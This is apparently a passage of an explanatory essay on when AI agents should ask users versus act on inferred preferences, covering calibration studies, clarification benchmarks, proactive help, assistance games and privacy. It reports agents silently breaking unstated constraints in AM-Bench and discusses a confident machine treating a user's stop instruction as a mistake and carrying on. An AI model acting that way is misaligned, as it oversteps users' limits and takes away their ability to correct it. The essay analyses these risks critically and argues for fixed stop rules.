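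Acting on an inferred intention may not help, even when the system is sure of it. In Ascarza's experiments, retention offers did not work best on the customers who were most likely to leave.

Meta and OpenAI both currently make their agents ask before spending money. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that users must approve each purchase, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that Dots users must also approve each purchase, but that OpenAI expects them to delegate more over time. Lower-stakes steps need less permission. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy without asking, but waits for approval before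 requesting a refund.

### Can an agent trust its own probabilities?

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. If an agent is 99% confident that people want certain tickets, but they want them only 90% of the time, it will buy the tickets without asking. That is worth 4 per ticket on average, whereas asking would have been worth 8.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models are calibrated about what users want. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured calibration on 500 typed requests, which are easier to interpret than behaviour. Among the models that were right more than half the time, the best calibrated had an average gap of 6.6 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The worst calibrated of all the models had a gap of 77 points. These two models are small, and larger ones may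 do better, but an agent that should act only when it is more than 98% confident has very little room for calibration error.

Confidence that a model states in words may be even less useful. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared four models' confidence in their recommendations with whether the recommended items existed in the catalogue. Average confidence ranged only from 67 to 86 out of 100, while the share of items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. Stated confidence can therefore be about the same whether or not most of the recommended items exist. The study didn't test whether users wanted the items.

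Asking for approval could help to fix this, because each answer shows whether an inference was right. But a company would need several hundred answers to reliably distinguish an agent that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, because in 100 cases the first makes about two mistakes and the second about five.

### Models often don't ask

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting a folder's permissions, with vague or incomplete instructions. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and context). Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth.

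Agents rarely asked when the missing information was a constraint, such as which files they must not open. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke at least one of the omitted constraints. This is dangerous because the user sees a finished job and has no reason to suspect a problem.

Agents also tend to rely on old preferences when they should check them. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied conversations in which a simulated user's preference was clear, had become uncertain or had changed. For example, a user who likes savoury food might mention exploring bakeries, and later say she now enjoys something sweet. The researchers asked people which kind of reply they preferred, then tested eight models.

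| State of the preference | People who preferred a reply that acted on the original preference | Models' replies that mainly did so | Models' replies of a suitable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 9% | 59% | 37% |
| Changed | 6% | 52% | 48% |

When the preference was uncertain, people's choices were split fairly evenly among replies that asked for information, checked whether the preference still held, or offered several options. Given four replies in these cases, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 82% of the time, but they wrote one themselves only 37% of the time.

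Telling a model to ask more questions isn't a reliable solution. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Calculating the value of each question before asking it seems to work better. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model listed several things the user might want and scored how well each fitted the conversation. The system then simulated the user's answers to possible questions and estimated how much each answer would improve its final action. It asked a question only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking.

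In simulated cooking tasks, this system satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The system also scored about six percentage points higher than a method that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answers afterwards. All the users in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how real people would react to the questions.

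### What a question costs

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured the burden of questions in customer-service tasks. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Human judges compared conversations with the same number of questions, and those who saw a difference agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which was more tiring.

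The researchers then limited how many questions eight models could ask.

| Limit | Reduction in burden | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

The best limit on the number of questions depends on how well a model asks them. In telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 on average and scored 31.9 points higher.

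AI systems can also ask too little. In a shopping task, simulated customers had about seven requirements that they revealed only when asked. Even when the models could ask unlimited questions, they learned only 31% of these requirements. In software tasks, though, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often stopped improving or got worse as agents asked more, partly because the answers added irrelevant information.

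A question may also be more of a burden to someone who has already answered many. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, so that a question about one leaves less time for the others. A tired user might also start approving requests without reading them. In the train ticket example, if the user approved one in five unwanted purchases, the value of asking at *p* = 0.8 would fall from 7 to 5.

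### Help that nobody requested

An agent that offers help unprompted has to infer whether someone needs help and when they would want it. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 scenarios built from fictional people's emails, calendars and other records. For example, a trip in someone's calendar might justify reminding them to pack supplies, but not buying the supplies for them. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, including decisions to do nothing.

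The annotators accepted 55% of the responses overall and 73% of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. The two best models took no action in about 30% of cases, while seven of the other eight did so in 5% or less. However, the annotators were judging help for fictional people, and people might be more or less tolerant of an agent that interrupts their own work.

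In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional programmers over five days, during which they received 229 unrequested suggestions for improving their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after they had committed (saved) a finished set of changes, but dismissed 62% of those that appeared just after they had rejected an AI edit.

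The study was small, and programmers may engage with a suggestion without finding it useful. But the more welcome suggestions followed an event the software could observe directly, so it didn't have to infer the programmer's state of mind. Some health apps do try to infer a user's state of mind when they choose a moment to help. In education, *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) found that students who saw a tutor's unrequested help as annoying were less willing to accept it.

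### Machines that stay uncertain

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a general framework for such decisions, now known as an assistance game. A person and a machine share the goal of giving the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each thing she might want, then updates these probabilities based on what she says and does. Asking questions and accepting corrections therefore help the machine pursue the shared goal.

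For example, suppose a machine is 90% sure that a man wants a morning flight and starts to book one, but he tells it to stop. The machine assumes that people stop a booking they want 5% of the time and one they don't want 90% of the time. The probability that he wants the flight falls to:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

The main objection is that the machine defers only while it is uncertain. If it had been 99.9% sure, the same calculation would still leave it 98.2% sure after he told it to stop. Under the rule for the train ticket, it would treat his instruction as a mistake and carry on. This would be especially dangerous if its confidence came from a wrong assumption about how he makes choices. The example of the two smokers showed that behaviour alone may never reveal such an error.

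Defenders can reply that if the machine's 98.2% were accurate, carrying on would usually give him what he wanted. On their view, the problem is unjustified certainty, so designers should make the machine allow for possibilities its model leaves out. This is a good reply in principle, but nobody can list everything a model leaves out. A fixed rule that the machine must always stop when told to is safer, though the machine then obeys because of the rule and not because it is uncertain. The requirement that Muse and Dots get approval for each purchase is a rule of this kind.

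### Judging a recommendation later

Corrections come too late if people discover a problem only after the agent has finished. Someone may approve a hotel on Monday and find out on Saturday that it is next to a building site. An agent that learns only from Monday's approval will count the booking as a success.

Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension that asks people to re-rate their conversations with chatbots. Eight people first rated conversations soon after having them. If they later opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension asked for a second rating. It collected 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in each pair 44 hours apart on average.

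Trust changed in 40 of the pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another used a chatbot's travel plan to choose hotels and sights but found it less dependable for prices.

This is weak evidence that people generally become more critical. Of the five reported measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and one such result in five tests could easily be due to chance. People might also give lower ratings the second time because the extension had made them think harder about chatbots. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how often the chatbot agreed with her.

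Later ratings can also be unfair, as when a good restaurant recommendation leads to a bad evening because the chef was ill. An agent should learn from the earlier rating, the later one, and the reason for any change, since "the price was wrong" calls for a different correction from "I was unlucky".

### Inferences that confirm themselves

When an agent acts on a guess about what someone wants, its actions can produce evidence that seems to confirm the guess. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a woman prefers Italian restaurants, and suggests only Italian ones. It assumes that she will accept 90% of its suggestions if she has this preference and 50% if she doesn't. In fact, she would accept 90% of suggestions for any kind of restaurant.

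If she accepts six suggestions in a row, which has a 53% chance, the agent's confidence rises to 98.1%. It may then start booking Italian restaurants without asking. Her record will be full of Italian dinners, and another analyst studying it would probably reach the same conclusion.

Acting on an inference can also make it true. If an employer stops training the staff whom a model expects to leave, some may leave for that reason, and the model will seem more accurate than it was. After months of Italian dinners, the woman might come to prefer them. The inference would then be correct, but the agent would have shaped the preference it was meant to serve. The opposite can happen in a clinic, where a correct warning may look like a false alarm because the treatment worked.

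The agent could address this problem by suggesting a different cuisine at random one time in ten. If she accepted Thai restaurants just as often, it would learn that her acceptances said little about Italian food. More data of the same kind wouldn't show this. An employer could likewise ignore the model's predictions for a random group of staff and see how many left. When a mistake could do serious harm, random variation is harder to justify and asking is usually better. Even a random test can't settle whether a preference the agent helped create should count as what she wants.

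### Privacy

So far the harms in the rule have come from unwanted acts and interruptions, but some people would object to the inference itself. Someone planning to leave her job or her husband may have told nobody. An accurate inference could harm her more than a wrong one if her employer or husband learned of it, although a false inference could also lead an employer to punish a loyal employee.

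Permission to use data doesn't determine whether an agent should act on what it infers from the data. A user who lets an agent read her inbox to find a delivery date may also give it enough information to infer that she is looking for work. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain the problem. It holds that whether sharing information respects privacy depends on the setting, the purpose and how the information was collected. A networking site may help a job-seeker by showing her profile to recruiters, but it shouldn't tell her current employer that she is looking.

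Companies can limit some of these uses. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. The extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built kept browsing records on the user's own computer. For each new event, it asked permission to share only the relevant sites from the time between a conversation and the related email. Asking each time gives people more control than asking once at the start, but it also interrupts them more often.

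Defenders of personal agents can point out that people want help they don't have to spell out, and that an agent can't provide it without making inferences, but this doesn't justify collecting everything. If nothing in the woman's messages could move *p* outside the range from 0.1 to 0.98, the agent should ask about the train ticket whether or not it reads them, so reading them would intrude on her privacy without sparing her the question.

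Asking has privacy risks too. If an agent asks a user "Shall I find you a divorce lawyer?" on a screen the whole family can see, it has revealed its inference before she can answer. On sensitive matters, the agent may do better to wait until the user raises the subject, even if it is almost certain what she intends.
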